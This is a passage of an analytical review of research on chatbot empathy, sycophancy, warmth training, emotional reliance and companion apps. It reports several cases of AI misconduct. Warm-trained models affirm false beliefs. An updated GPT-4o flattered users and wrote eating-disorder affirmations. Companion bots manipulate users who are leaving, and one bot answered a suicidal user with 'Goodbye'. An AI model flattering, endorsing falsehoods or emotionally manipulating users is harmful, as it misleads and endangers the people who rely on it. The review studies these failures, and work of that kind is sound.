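With the averages, the formula gives 10 − |4 − 0.8 × 5| = 10, a perfect score for a reply that ignores the question. Scoring each feature separately and then averaging gives 4.5, which is more sensible. The high alpha in SENSE-7 shows only that users' ratings of what they received were correlated. It doesn't justify using a single quantity, because a user who wants one kind of empathy may not accept another.

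Even separate scores wouldn't measure whether the reply is true. Suppose two chatbots both mention the mother's operation and her warfarin, but one says that ibuprofen is fine and the other warns that taking it with warfarin raises the risk of serious bleeding. If their tone is the same, they would get the same scores, even though the first reply could put the mother in hospital.

The scale is also unclear. The 10 in the formula suggests that demand and supply run from 0 to 10, but Juan and colleagues don't state a range. On that range, with α at 0.8, a reply with no empathy for a user who needs as much as possible scores 0, while the most effusive reply to a user who wants none scores 2. The formula therefore penalises too much empathy less than too little. On the 1-to-5 scale of SENSE-7, no reply could score below 5.8.

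Measuring demand from a message may be even harder. "My father died this morning" contains no feeling words and little detail, but it calls for a great deal of care. Some SENSE-7 participants rated replies lower for lacking things they had never asked for, such as videos. When Suh and colleagues had GPT-4o read whole conversations and predict the users' empathy ratings, it chose the right level 48.7% of the time, compared with 47% for always guessing "very good".

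Juan and colleagues haven't tested the formula on users. They plan to apply it to an existing set of conversations that already has empathy labels. That would show whether the scores can be computed, but not whether users find high-scoring replies more suitable. SENSE-7 provides a partial check because it records both how much empathy people wanted and how much they perceived. The amount they wanted did not predict the amount they perceived (p = 0.325), but this doesn't show whether a closer match would have pleased them more.

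Shayegani and colleagues came closer to testing this. They trained small language models to adjust their empathy to the task, and report that the average gap between desired and perceived empathy fell from 0.49 to 0.12. But the 0.12 comes from a model that predicts users' ratings, and its predictions had a correlation of only 0.43 with real ratings. Shayegani and colleagues acknowledge that studies with people are still needed to test whether matching expectations makes users more satisfied.

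### Showing the chatbot's "thinking"

Many chatbots now display some "thinking" before they answer. In *Watching AI Think*, Cox, Martin-Lise and colleagues (2026) used this feature to change how a chatbot came across. They had 234 people describe a habit they wanted to improve and a situation that had upset them, and GPT-4o replied to each with a brief suggestion. Before each suggestion, one group saw a panel for five seconds with text about being supportive and non-judgemental, a second saw text about reliable expertise, and a third saw no panel. The prompt for the suggestion was the same in all three groups.

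| Average score (0 to 100) | Supportive thinking | Expert thinking | No thinking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perceived empathy | 55.6 | 52.2 | 45.8 |
| Emotional responsiveness | 49.1 | 39.2 | 35.2 |
| Understanding and trust | 65.4 | 71.6 | 61.7 |

The first row combines the other two. Supportive thinking raised perceived empathy by about 10 points over no thinking (p = 0.027), though the advice was designed to be no more empathetic. The panel's wording may not account for all of this, because the no-thinking group had no panel and no five-second display, and several participants took the pause as a sign of effort. Comparing the two groups with panels is fairer. They did not differ significantly in overall empathy, but supportive thinking scored higher for emotional responsiveness (p = 0.047).

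The experiment therefore gives some evidence that a chatbot can seem more empathetic without giving better advice. It also complicates Juan and colleagues' formula, because if the panel counts as part of the supply, a developer could raise a chatbot's appropriateness score by adding a few kind sentences before an unchanged answer.

Each conversation had only one reply, so Cox and colleagues couldn't observe whether the effect would last. Some participants already found the supportive thinking patronising or fake. Another liked the basic answer but was disappointed because the thinking had led them to expect something more empathetic and personal.

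## Training models to sound warm: effects on accuracy and agreement

Adding supportive "thinking" to GPT-4o did not make its advice any warmer. Developers can also retrain a model to be friendlier, but this may change the content of its replies as well as their tone. In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) trained five language models to be warmer and then checked how often they answered questions correctly.

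### Five models made warmer

The models, all now old, were GPT-4o, Mistral Small, Qwen 2.5 32B and two sizes of Llama 3.1. Ibrahim and colleagues built the training material from conversations that ChatGPT users had donated to a public collection. They sampled equally from factual questions, requests for advice, creative tasks and other types, which gave them 1,617 conversations with 3,667 replies. GPT-4o then rewrote every reply to sound warmer. *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025), the earlier version of the paper, includes the instructions for the rewrite, which were to use empathy, reassurance, informal language and validation of the user's feelings while preserving all factual details.

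The five models learned to imitate these rewritten replies, much as MIME learned to imitate human listeners. The training did not reward them for agreeing with users or winning their approval.

To measure warmth, the researchers used GPT-2, a small early language model, to estimate how likely each reply would be after openings such as "My friend said" and "The stranger said". A reply counts as warmer the more it fits the friendly openings. Scores rose sharply during the first two passes through the training data and then levelled off, so the researchers tested the models trained for two passes. Human raters also found these models warmer than the originals.

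The researchers then gave the original and warm models questions from four standard tests, 125 from Disinfo and 500 from each of the others.

| Test | Subject | Rise in errors after warmth training (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| MedQA | medical knowledge | 8.6 |
| TruthfulQA | common misconceptions | 8.4 |
| Disinfo | conspiracy theories | 5.4 |
| TriviaQA | general knowledge | 4.9 |

The original models had error rates between 4% and 35%, depending on the test. In a regression that controlled for test and model, warmth training raised the error rate by an average of 7.43 percentage points. The coefficient of 0.4266 means that training multiplied the odds of a wrong answer by about 1.53 (e^0.4266), so a model that originally got 20% wrong would get about 28% wrong. The paper's abstract gives a rise of 10 to 30 percentage points, which is more than the average for any of the four tests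 and presumably describes particular models and conditions.

Some of the errors could be dangerous. According to *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* (2026), the Oxford Internet Institute's summary for the public, most models will confirm that coughing does not stop a heart attack, but a warm model called coughing "an interesting response" to one.

### When the user is sad or mistaken

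Ibrahim and colleagues repeated the questions with a personal statement added to each. In each statement, the user expressed an emotion, described their relationship to the chatbot, or said how much was at stake.

| Addition to the question | Extra errors by warm models (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| None | 7.43 |
| Any emotion | 8.87 |
| Sadness | 11.9 |
| How much is at stake | 7.42 |
| Any relationship to the chatbot | 6.55 |
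| Admiration or deference | 5.24 |

Sadness widened the gap between warm and original models by 60%. Anger, which has the same polarity, did not change it significantly. A rule that adjusts a chatbot's behaviour by polarity alone would not account for this difference.

In another variation, the user suggested a wrong answer, such as London for the capital of France. The warm models' error rate was then 11 percentage points higher than the originals', and 12.1 points higher if the user also expressed an emotion. In the same analysis, the gap was 6.8 points when the user did neither. So more than half of the 12.1-point gap was present without any stated belief or emotion, and the rest reflects the warm models' greater tendency to go along with the user when both are present. The researchers summarise the change by saying that warm models are about 40% more likely to affirm a false belief.

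In the paper's illustration, a user who has been feeling down thinks the Earth is flat. The warm model expresses sympathy and agrees that the Earth is flat, while the original model corrects the mistake but doesn't respond to the user's mood.

People seldom say they are sad and then ask a trivia question, and Ibrahim and colleagues acknowledge that their tests may overstate the risk if such messages are rare. The tests could also understate the risk, because in personal conversations the user's belief is often about what upset them, which makes it harder to contradict. The researchers report early evidence that warm models also affirm users too readily when giving personal advice.

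### What the cold models rule out

Any further training can damage a model, so warmth might not have caused the errors. To check, Ibrahim and colleagues trained Qwen, the larger Llama and GPT-4o on the same conversations with the replies rewritten in a direct, concise and emotionally neutral "cold" style. The cold models' error rates ranged from 3 percentage points above the originals' to 13 below. They were consistently lower than the warm models' rates, and the difference was statistically significant in 79% of conditions.

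This makes it unlikely that retraining as such, or the choice of conversations, caused the errors. A general loss of ability is also unlikely, because the warm models did about as well as the originals on tests of broad knowledge and mathematics, except that the smaller Llama lost 8.6 points on the knowledge test. The warm models also refused harmful requests about as often as the originals. Warm replies were shorter, and shorter replies contained more errors, but adjusting for length reduced the effect only from 7.43 points to 6.99.

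The comparison is less exact for GPT-4o. Cold training was unstable for that model, so the researchers used a lower learning rate, and each training step changed the model less. The cold version may have stayed accurate partly because it stayed closer to the original. The warm and cold training settings were identical for Qwen and Llama.

The cold models also can't show which part of warmth causes the errors, since the rewritten replies combined empathy, reassurance, validation and informality. Directness itself may improve accuracy, because a model trained to be direct may contradict users more readily. It would help to test a model trained on replies that are both warm and direct, such as "I'm sorry it's been such a hard week. No, the Earth is round."

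GPT-4o might also have softened some facts while rewriting the replies, despite its instructions. Ibrahim and colleagues compared 50 of the rewritten replies with the originals. If 2% of all the replies had contained a softened fact, a sample of 50 would have had a 36% chance of including none (0.98^50). But softened facts can't fully explain the loss of accuracy, because the researchers also gave the original models the warmth instructions without retraining them. Accuracy often fell then too, though the drops were smaller and less consistent. When the question included a false belief, accuracy fell by as much as 14 points for Qwen and 12 for Llama.

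### Acknowledging a feeling without endorsing a belief

The instructions to validate feelings and preserve facts are compatible. Suppose a user writes, "My friend was late last week, so today I left her standing in the rain for half an hour. Now she won't talk to me. I'm so hurt, and she had it coming." The message expresses hurt and the belief that the friend deserved it. A reply can acknowledge the hurt with or without endorsing the belief.

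| Tone | Endorses the belief | Disputes the belief |
|---|---|---|
| Warm | "That sounds so painful. You only did to her what she did to you." | "It hurts when a friend goes silent. But leaving her in the rain on purpose was unkind, and I'd apologise." |
| Neutral | "Your response was proportionate to her lateness." | "Leaving her in the rain on purpose was wrong. You should apologise." |

A chatbot can acknowledge that the user is hurt without judging whether the friend deserved to get wet. Both warm replies acknowledge the hurt, so a rater asked only whether a reply recognises the user's feelings might score them equally. MIME's mimicry rule would also treat them alike, because it depends only on the polarity of the user's emotion.

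The warm models seem to have learned to accommodate users as well as to sound warm, although their training examples were meant to change only the tone. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that this comes from human writing, in which warm language often accompanies white lies and softened truths. A model that learns to produce more warm language may therefore also become more accommodating. They also suggest that people who rate replies during a model's earlier training reward warmth over correctness. The experiment doesn't test either explanation. Anthropic's researchers found a similar link when they strengthened the "loving" vector inside Claude, which made it more sycophantic.

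### How agreement affects users' judgement

*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) examines how agreement affects the people who receive it. The researchers first found that 11 language models endorsed users' actions 49% more often than people did. The test messages included 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. The forum had judged all of these posters to be in the wrong, but the models sided with them in 51% of cases. In an example that The Decoder reprints, someone had hung their rubbish on a tree in a park without bins. GPT-4o called the person's intention to clean up "commendable", while the top-voted human reply explained that visitors to such parks should take their rubbish home.

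Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In two of them, participants imagined being in a conflict and read a reply that either endorsed or criticised their behaviour. In the third, participants discussed a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot for eight turns. All participants then rated, from 1 to 7, how right they had been and how willing they were to repair the relationship, for instance by apologising.

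| Experiment | Participants | Effect of endorsement on feeling in the right | Effect on willingness to repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined conflict, warm or neutral tone | 804 | +2.04 | −1.45 |
| Imagined conflict, "human" or "AI" label | 801 | +1.53 | −1.03 |
| Real conflict, live chat | 800 | +1.04 | −0.49 |

The experiment that varied tone used the same four combinations as the replies about the friend in the rain. Endorsement had a large effect on how people judged the conflict, but tone had no significant effect and did not change how persuasive endorsement was. Labelling the reply as written by a human or by AI did not significantly change these judgements either, although participants trusted the supposed human more.

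This finding is compatible with the warmth experiment because the two studies measured different things. Ibrahim and colleagues found that training a model for warmth makes it more likely to endorse a mistaken belief. Cheng and colleagues found that when a reply endorses someone's behaviour, a neutral tone does not protect that person from its effects. Making a sycophantic chatbot sound more formal, without making it agree less, would probably not help its users much.

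The experiments have no neutral condition, because participants tended to read neutral replies as approval. The figures therefore compare endorsement with criticism, and some of the difference may come from criticism making people doubt themselves. In the live chats, nobody established who had been at fault. Some participants may have been right not to apologise, so a lower willingness to repair isn't always a worse outcome. Fault is clearer in the imagined conflicts, where the forum had judged the person to be in the wrong. The ratings record intentions immediately after a reply, and the researchers did not follow up on what people did. However, they had participants write to the other person in the conflict, and 75% of those who had received criticism apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had received endorsement.

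Endorsing replies were also less likely to mention the other person or consider their point of view, which may help explain the effect on apologies. Ratings of perceived empathy usually concern only the user, so they don't measure whether a reply considers anyone else. For example, a reply about the friend in the rain could show a perfect understanding of the user's hurt but no understanding of the friend's.

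Participants nevertheless preferred the endorsing replies, rating them 9% to 15% higher for quality. They also trusted the chatbot more and, in the two experiments for which the paper gives a percentage, were 13% more willing to use it again. Many called the sycophantic chatbots "objective" or "fair". A company that judged its chatbot by users' ratings would have reason to make it more sycophantic.

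### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI had already run into this problem with an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, released on 24 and 25 April 2025. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions. According to a Bloomberg report cited in *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, a person pretending to have an eating disorder asked ChatGPT for affirmations celebrating hunger and dizziness, and it wrote them.

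OpenAI trains its models partly by reinforcement learning, in which a model writes replies, several reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring replies more likely. The April update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI's early assessment was that this and other changes, including changes to memory and data freshness, together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

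A small invented example shows how this can happen. Suppose a frank reply scores 8 on the main signal and 5 on user approval, while a flattering reply scores 6 and 9. If only the main signal counts, the frank reply wins by 8 to 6. If approval has a weight of 0.4 and the main signal 0.6, the totals are

frank: 0.6 × 8 + 0.4 × 5 = 6.8

flattering: 0.6 × 6 + 0.4 × 9 = 7.2

and training favours flattery. The switch happens once approval has more than a third of the weight, even though no one has changed either signal's opinion of the two replies.

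OpenAI's tests did not catch the problem before release. Its standard evaluations looked good, but none of those used to approve a release measured sycophancy. In an A/B test, the small group of users who tried the new model seemed to like it. Some expert testers reported that the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI gave more weight to the users' response and released the update, a decision it later called "the wrong call". Like the training, the A/B test relied on users' approval, so it was likely to reward the behaviour that the thumbs-up signal had encouraged.

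By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI had noticed a problem with the model. It changed the system prompt that night and on Monday began restoring the earlier version, which took about a day. It also promised to test for sycophancy before releases and to let behavioural problems block a release even when the metrics look good. By October 2025, OpenAI also had evaluations for emotional reliance.

Ibrahim and colleagues cite this episode as a sign that the trade-off between warmth and accuracy already affects deployed systems, but it is weaker evidence for that than their own experiment. Part of the update did concern personality. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* mentions adjustments meant to make the model's default personality "more intuitive and effective". But the thumbs-up signal rewards whatever users like, which can include agreement without warmth. OpenAI's longer account doesn't measure how much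 each change contributed. The warmth experiment increased agreement without an approval signal, so either warmth or the approval signal could have been enough on its own, and both may have contributed in April 2025.

### Training for warmth and accuracy together

Ibrahim and colleagues don't claim that every way of making a model warmer will make it less accurate. They suggest rewarding both warmth and accuracy during training, or using examples of warm but honest disagreement, such as replies by skilled therapists. Their own training examples came from ordinary conversations, few of which probably showed a kind person telling someone they were wrong.

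A single reply can be both warm and accurate, as Claude's ordinary answer to the frightened painter was, but it is harder to tell whether a model can reliably produce such replies.

In August 2025, OpenAI made GPT-5 "warmer and friendlier" after users complained that it was too formal. According to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI just made GPT-5 'warmer and friendlier' with a big personality update*, OpenAI reported no rise in sycophancy in internal tests. If that is right, a modest increase in warmth need not make a model more agreeable. But OpenAI described the changes as subtle, with touches such as "Good question", and its announcement gave no figures. Futurism's *Leave 4o Alone* objected that OpenAI hadn't explained how praising users' questions differs from sycophancy. One difference may be that "Good question" doesn't endorse any belief, though it is still flattery if the question was poor.

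*Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) provides broader but less direct evidence. It tested OpenAI's models against the Model Spec, the company's public description of how it wants them to behave, which covers honesty and factual accuracy as well as personality and tone. GPT-4o complied in 72% of cases, GPT-5 Thinking in 89% and GPT-5.4 Thinking, a later model, in 87%. GPT-5 Thinking beat GPT-4o by at least 10 points in almost every main section of the Spec, so improvement in one area did not require an obvious sacrifice in another.

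These results don't settle how warmth affects accuracy and agreement. Guo and Wolfe don't report a separate score for sycophancy, and their 596 prompts cover 225 topics, fewer than three per topic. The prompts are mostly simple, everyday requests, and GPT-5 Thinking graded all the replies, including its own. The newer models are also more capable, which could hide any harm from warmth. Measuring that harm would require training the same current model with and without added warmth, as Ibrahim and colleagues did with older ones, and testing both versions on users who are both upset and mistaken.

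### What OpenAI's rules ask for

OpenAI had rules against sycophancy before the April 2025 update, but written rules were not enough to prevent it. In the February 2025 version of its Model Spec, OpenAI described the default style as "warm, empathetic, and helpful" and also instructed the model to act as a "firm sounding board", The Decoder reported.

In October 2026, OpenAI reorganised its Model Spec around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care (*An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*). Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) describes care as attending to the circumstances of the people affected, following social and professional norms, and doing reliable work. This definition doesn't mention a warm tone, and it covers people other than the user, such as the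 friend in the rain.

OpenAI also retired most of its detailed guidance on style, and the model's style should now adapt to what people prefer. The model should still approach questions objectively by default. It can argue for one side if a user asks, but not merely because it guesses that the user wants to hear that side. The Spec thus lets users choose the tone more freely than the content. In the warmth experiment, though, simply instructing a model to be warm sometimes lowered its accuracy, so a user who asks for a gentler tone might also get less accurate answers. The models in that experiment are old, and current ones may be better at changing their tone without changing the content.

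*OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a passage that warns equally against a model that "optimizes for immediate approval" and one that decides for itself what a user "really" wants. In the passage's example, a user might later regret sending an angry email. The model can point this out and help the user reflect, but should not treat its prediction of regret as the user's decision. A good reply could therefore acknowledge the anger, question whether the email is fair, and still help write it if the user wants to go ahead.

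Mowshowitz criticises OpenAI for removing language about kindness and loving humanity from its Model Spec as if that language were only a matter of style. He also finds many of the Spec's new examples too easy to help a model with difficult cases. OpenAI acknowledges that its models do not yet fully follow the Spec.

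## Emotional reliance on deployed chatbots

The experiments on warmth and agreement covered a single reply or a short chat, but many people turn to chatbots for comfort over months. *When lonely hearts turn to AI* (Laine Perfas, 2026) cites a survey in which more than a quarter of US adults used chatbots for personal, emotional or social purposes. Emotional reliance means depending on a chatbot for such support to a degree that may harm the user or displace other people. A reply can seem empathetic and suit the moment yet still contribute to this reliance over hundreds of exchanges.

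### What ChatGPT's records show

OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab published two linked studies in March 2025. The first, *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe et al., 2025), used a language model to check more than 3 million conversations for emotional cues, such as a user seeking support or the chatbot using a pet name. To protect privacy, no person read the conversations. The researchers focused on Advanced Voice Mode, which lets people talk aloud with ChatGPT. They compared a random sample of its users with "power users", who ranked among its 1,000 heaviest users on at least one day.

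Emotional use was concentrated in a small group. Among about 6,000 power users, most triggered a typical cue in fewer than 1% of their conversations. The cues appeared regularly in the top tenth, and for a few people they appeared in more than half of their conversations. Phang and colleagues also received 4,076 survey responses. Only a minority of respondents considered ChatGPT a friend, but their conversations contained more emotional cues.

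OpenAI's *Early methods for studying affective use and emotional well-being on ChatGPT* (2025), a summary written jointly with MIT, reports that emotional engagement is rare. This is compatible with the survey of US adults, which counted people rather than conversations. Someone who asks for recipes all week and talks about a divorce on Sunday would be in the quarter of adults reported in the survey, but would contribute only one emotional conversation to the summary's data. ChatGPT also had more than 400 million weekly users at the time, so if one in a thousand relied on it heavily, that would be more than 400,000 people.

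We can't tell from usage records whether ChatGPT made anyone reliant. In a preliminary sample, most emotional cues appeared 3 to 10 times as often in voice conversations as in text. But text conversations contained more emotional cues in the second study, which randomly assigned participants to type or speak, so the first result doesn't establish that voice draws out emotion. People who choose to speak to ChatGPT probably differ from people who type.

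### The four-week trial

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports the second study, a randomised trial. Of 2,539 people recruited, 981 completed it. They used ChatGPT, running GPT-4o, for at least five minutes a day over 28 days. Each person was randomly assigned a form of chatbot (text, a neutral voice or an emotionally engaging voice) and a kind of conversation (personal, non-personal or open-ended), giving nine conditions of about 109 people each.

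The table gives the main regression coefficients. The loneliness scale runs from 1 to 4, and the emotional dependence and problematic use scales run from 1 to 5. Emotional dependence covers distress at separation from the chatbot and a feeling of needing it, while problematic use means excessive or compulsive use with harmful consequences.

| Factor | What decided it | Loneliness | Emotional dependence | Problematic use |
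|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral voice instead of text | chance | −0.04 | −0.07 | −0.03 |
| Engaging voice instead of text | chance | −0.03 | −0.11 | −0.04 |
| Personal instead of open-ended conversation | chance | +0.03 | −0.06 | −0.03 |
| More time per day | the participant | +0.03 | +0.10 | +0.04 |

The engaging voice did not make people more dependent. Text users ended the month slightly more dependent than either voice group. Personal conversations made people slightly lonelier but also slightly less dependent than open-ended ones did.

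Fang and colleagues adjusted the voice results for time spent with the chatbot, so the results are not purely experimental. People with the engaging voice used the chatbot for an average of 6.16 minutes a day, compared with 4.35 for text users. If an engaging voice does harm by keeping people talking, the adjustment removes that harm from the results. The advantages of voice also faded among people who used it for longer each day, and heavy users of the neutral voice socialised less than heavy users of text.

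Daily time spent with the chatbot had the most worrying associations, including less socialising with real people, but the researchers did not assign it. Heavy use may make people lonely, or lonely people may use chatbots more. Fang and colleagues adjusted for loneliness at the start of the study, which helps, but someone whose relationship ended in the second week would probably become lonelier and talk to ChatGPT more, without either change causing the other. OpenAI accordingly describes the link with extended use as a correlation.

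The trial also had no group that did not use a chatbot. On average, participants became slightly less lonely and socialised slightly less over the month, and Fang and colleagues acknowledge that holidays or the season could explain both changes.

In an exploratory analysis directly relevant to mimicry, Fang and colleagues found that participants who felt that the chatbot was affected by their emotions and shared them (perceived emotional contagion) were more dependent on it at the end of the study. Those who felt that it recognised their negative emotions and was concerned about them socialised more with other people. Perhaps it is better for users if a chatbot seems concerned about them than if it seems to share their emotions. But participants rated the chatbot only at the end, so dependence may have led them to see it as sharing their feelings.

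### Later studies of attachment

Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, steered Llama 3.1 70B towards or away from "relationship-seeking" behaviour, which included humour, simulated emotion, claims of lived experience and signs of investment in the user. In the main trial, 2,028 UK adults each talked to one of five versions, assigned at random, for 5 to 10 minutes every weekday for four weeks.

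| Outcome | Effect of relationship-seeking versions, compared with relationship-avoiding ones |
|---|---|
| Feeling understood by and connected to the AI | +10.3 points out of 100 |
| Sadness when conversations ended | +6.0 points |
| Wish for AI companionship in future | +5.8 points |
| Reliance on the AI | +2.7 points |
| Helpfulness | no significant difference |
| Emotional health | no significant difference |
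| Social health, including loneliness | no significant difference |

Because people were randomly assigned to versions, this is good evidence that a chatbot's manner can create attachment. That manner didn't measurably improve their health, although people felt slightly better just after a conversation. Relationship-seeking versions were 11 points more engaging than the others in the first session but only 4 points more engaging by the twentieth, while sadness at parting grew. A company that tested its chatbot on first impressions would overestimate how much people would keep enjoying it.

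Attachment peaked at a moderate level of warmth, and the most relationship-seeking version put people off. Kirk and colleagues estimate that the median model released in 2025 was a little over halfway from the unsteered model to that peak.

Kirk and colleagues also sorted participants by their individual trends, because averages obscure the people of most concern. About 23% liked the AI less over time but became sadder about parting from it, a pattern the researchers treat as an early sign of dependency. They estimate that the AI's relationship-seeking behaviour produced one additional case of this pattern for every 23 people exposed to it. The pattern falls far short of addiction, and the study measured wanting the AI only through a weekly rating of that sadness.

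In *Living with AI Companions*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI, an app for chatting with invented characters, and reached 439 of them again about a year later. People who used the chatbots more intensively at first tended to do so later too, and sustained use went with lower well-being. Time with other people seems to account for much of this. More intensive use went with less in-person contact (coefficient −0.17), and more contact went with higher well-being (about 0.14). Multiplying the two coefficients gives a tiny indirect association of about −0.02.

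Zhang and colleagues interpret this as chatbots displacing human company. The data also fit the reverse explanation, because the follow-up survey measured chatbot use, in-person contact and well-being at the same time. For example, a person who moved to a new city and lost touch with friends might turn to Character.AI as a result. Nearly two-thirds of the original participants also didn't return for the follow-up.

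Few trials have a proper comparison group. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) summarises one in which 183 people either chatted daily with an AI companion or played word games for 21 days. The companion had no overall effect on loneliness or human relationships. *CoMPASS* (2026), which introduces a test of how chatbots respond to extreme attachment, cites two studies in which chatbots reduced loneliness about as much as human contact did. It also cites several that link companion use with greater loneliness. The average effect may well be close to zero, which would still allow some people to benefit a good deal and others to be harmed.

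### Mirroring in companion apps

ChatGPT and the steered Llama are general assistants, whereas companion apps such as Replika, Chai and Character.AI sell a relationship with the chatbot. *Illusions of Intimacy* examines how these companion chatbots respond to emotion. The study extracted more than 30,000 conversations from screenshots that users had posted on Reddit in 2022 and 2023, then scored each message for eight emotions on a scale from 0 to 1.

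The chatbots mirrored users' emotions weakly, and mirrored pleasant emotions most. When a user's joy score was 0.1 higher, the chatbot's next message scored 0.033 higher for joy on average. The corresponding rise was 0.017 for sadness and 0.011 for anger. Overall, the chatbots expressed more joy and optimism than users, and less anger.

The researchers also conclude that chatbots amplify emotion, but the evidence for this is weaker. They found that a chatbot's anger rose above its own average after a sharp rise in the user's anger. Mirroring would also produce this pattern, which doesn't show that the chatbot became angrier than the user. In another test, they found that the similarity between the emotional profiles of user and chatbot was significantly above zero, but this result was almost certain because the scores can't be negative. A better test compared real pairs of speakers with randomly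 matched ones, and the speakers in real pairs followed each other more closely.

Mirroring did the most damage when users wrote something harmful. The chatbots played along with roughly 60% to 70% of sexual and violent messages and about 45% of harassing ones, and refused fewer than one in ten. GPT-4.1 sorted these replies, and its labels matched human judgement only 61% of the time in a check. Following the user's lead is harmless in most role play, but it produced a terrible reply, "Goodbye", when one user wrote that no one would miss them and that they would try to end their life that night.

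People post screenshots because they are funny or shocking, so such exchanges are surely less common in ordinary use. The typical screenshot shows only five turns, too few to reveal how a relationship develops. *From Reliance to Overreliance* (2026) provides some evidence of this. It describes a participant whose companion, Alaric, said that it hurt to see the participant "remain stuck". The study raises the concern that such expressions of care may strengthen dependence. Another participant felt sad about venting to an AI "because it feels like I have no one else".

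### Appeals to users who want to leave

Some companions also use emotion to keep people talking. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) tested how six apps responded to goodbyes. GPT-4o played the user, exchanged four pairs of messages with a companion and then said it was leaving. The researchers repeated this 200 times per app and looked for replies that tried to prolong the conversation.

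| App | Manipulative replies to a goodbye (%) |
|---|---|
| PolyBuzz | 59.0 |
| Talkie | 57.0 |
| Replika | 31.0 |
| Character.AI | 26.5 |
| Chai | 13.5 |
| Flourish | 0 |

The paper's headline figure of 37% is the average for the first five apps. Including Flourish, a wellness app run by a public benefit corporation, lowers the average to 31%. The most common tactic was suggesting that the user was leaving too soon. Others included implying that the companion would suffer, hinting at something the user would miss, and writing as if the companion could physically stop the user from leaving.

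De Freitas and colleagues point out that these companies earn more when people stay longer, but the audit doesn't establish that anyone designed the replies to keep them there. "Grabs you by the arm" sounds like romantic fiction, and a model trained to play dramatic characters might write it without being instructed to. Flourish's result does show that a companion chatbot can let people leave.

The researchers then tested whether such replies keep people chatting. In one experiment, 1,161 adults chatted with a GPT-4 companion for 15 minutes, said goodbye and received one of six replies. Those who received a plain farewell sent an average of 0.23 further messages, compared with 3.60 for "before you go, I want to say one more thing" and 0.93 for "Please don't leave, I need you!"

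The most effective tactic for prolonging conversations was a cliffhanger, which contained little simulated emotion. Curiosity explained much of its effect. The other tactics worked partly by making people angry enough to answer back, and neither enjoyment nor guilt explained any of the extra messages. When De Freitas and colleagues read 250 of the continued conversations, they found that three-quarters of the participants had repeated that they were leaving. Many were polite about it, and one person reassured the pleading chatbot that it had been "more than enough".

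The participants were paid and had known the companion for only fifteen minutes. Someone who has confided in one for a year might feel guilt that they did not. Most of these replies are still inappropriate by any ordinary standard, because they disregard what the user has just said they want. In a final experiment, participants who encountered such tactics also reported a stronger intention to stop using the app, especially when the companion sounded needy or coercive.

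### What people tell a chatbot they find empathetic

Attachment can also lead people to give up privacy. Almost all of the 21 people whom Cao and colleagues interviewed thought a chatbot's empathy was a programmed imitation, and most believed it could not share their feelings or care about them. Yet almost all said they told chatbots more when the replies seemed empathetic, and some had disclosed details of grief and trauma.

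Users gave different reasons for confiding in chatbots. One felt "seen and understood" when a chatbot identified reasons for his feelings that he hadn't mentioned, and he became more willing to describe his past. Another said a friendly tone made it easy to let down his guard. A third liked that the chatbot had no real empathy, because there was no one to be embarrassed in front of. A few assumed, without good reason, that an app built to be empathetic would protect their data better. Most took no precautions, but a few avoided voice conversations because they found it too easy to say too much.

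Cao and colleagues recruited only people who had already perceived empathy in a chatbot, and people can be wrong about why they talked. The trial by Kirk and colleagues is a check on such self-reports. Relationship-seeking versions made people more comfortable sharing personal information, but only by 2.5 points out of 100, and the average across all versions was already 68. People seem willing to confide in almost any chatbot, and slightly more willing when it simulates warmth.

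### Whether simulated empathy deceives

Curry and Cercas Curry (2022) argue in *Computer says "No"* that conversational AI should not respond empathetically at all. They define empathy as understanding and sharing another person's emotion, and a chatbot can do neither. A chatbot that writes "I'm so sorry" is therefore faking empathy and, in effect, pretending to be human. It also gives users a false sense that their feelings have been validated, when nobody has considered whether those feelings are justified.

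The second half of Curry and Cercas Curry's argument concerns judgement and would hold even if no one were fooled. Anger can be useful. Someone angry at a boss who passes over the best candidate because of her gender may write a letter of complaint, and a chatbot that soothes the anger may prevent the letter. Pleasant emotions can also be mistaken, as when an uncle is proud of his nephew's maths results but the nephew cheated. A friend decides whether to calm or encourage someone partly by knowing their character. A chatbot that soothes every negative emotion and amplifies every positive one is what they call an "emotional pacifier", and it can't be held responsible if it soothes or encourages the wrong emotion.

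This is a serious objection to a rule based on polarity, since polarity doesn't indicate whether an emotion is justified. It is less convincing as an objection to empathetic replies in general, because a reply like "That sounds frustrating. What did your boss say?" acknowledges the anger without trying to soothe it. Curry and Cercas Curry allow that validation may help in psychotherapy or education. Their paper also predates most of today's chatbots, which can often infer a good deal about a situation, as Claude's warnings about chest pain and isolation showed.

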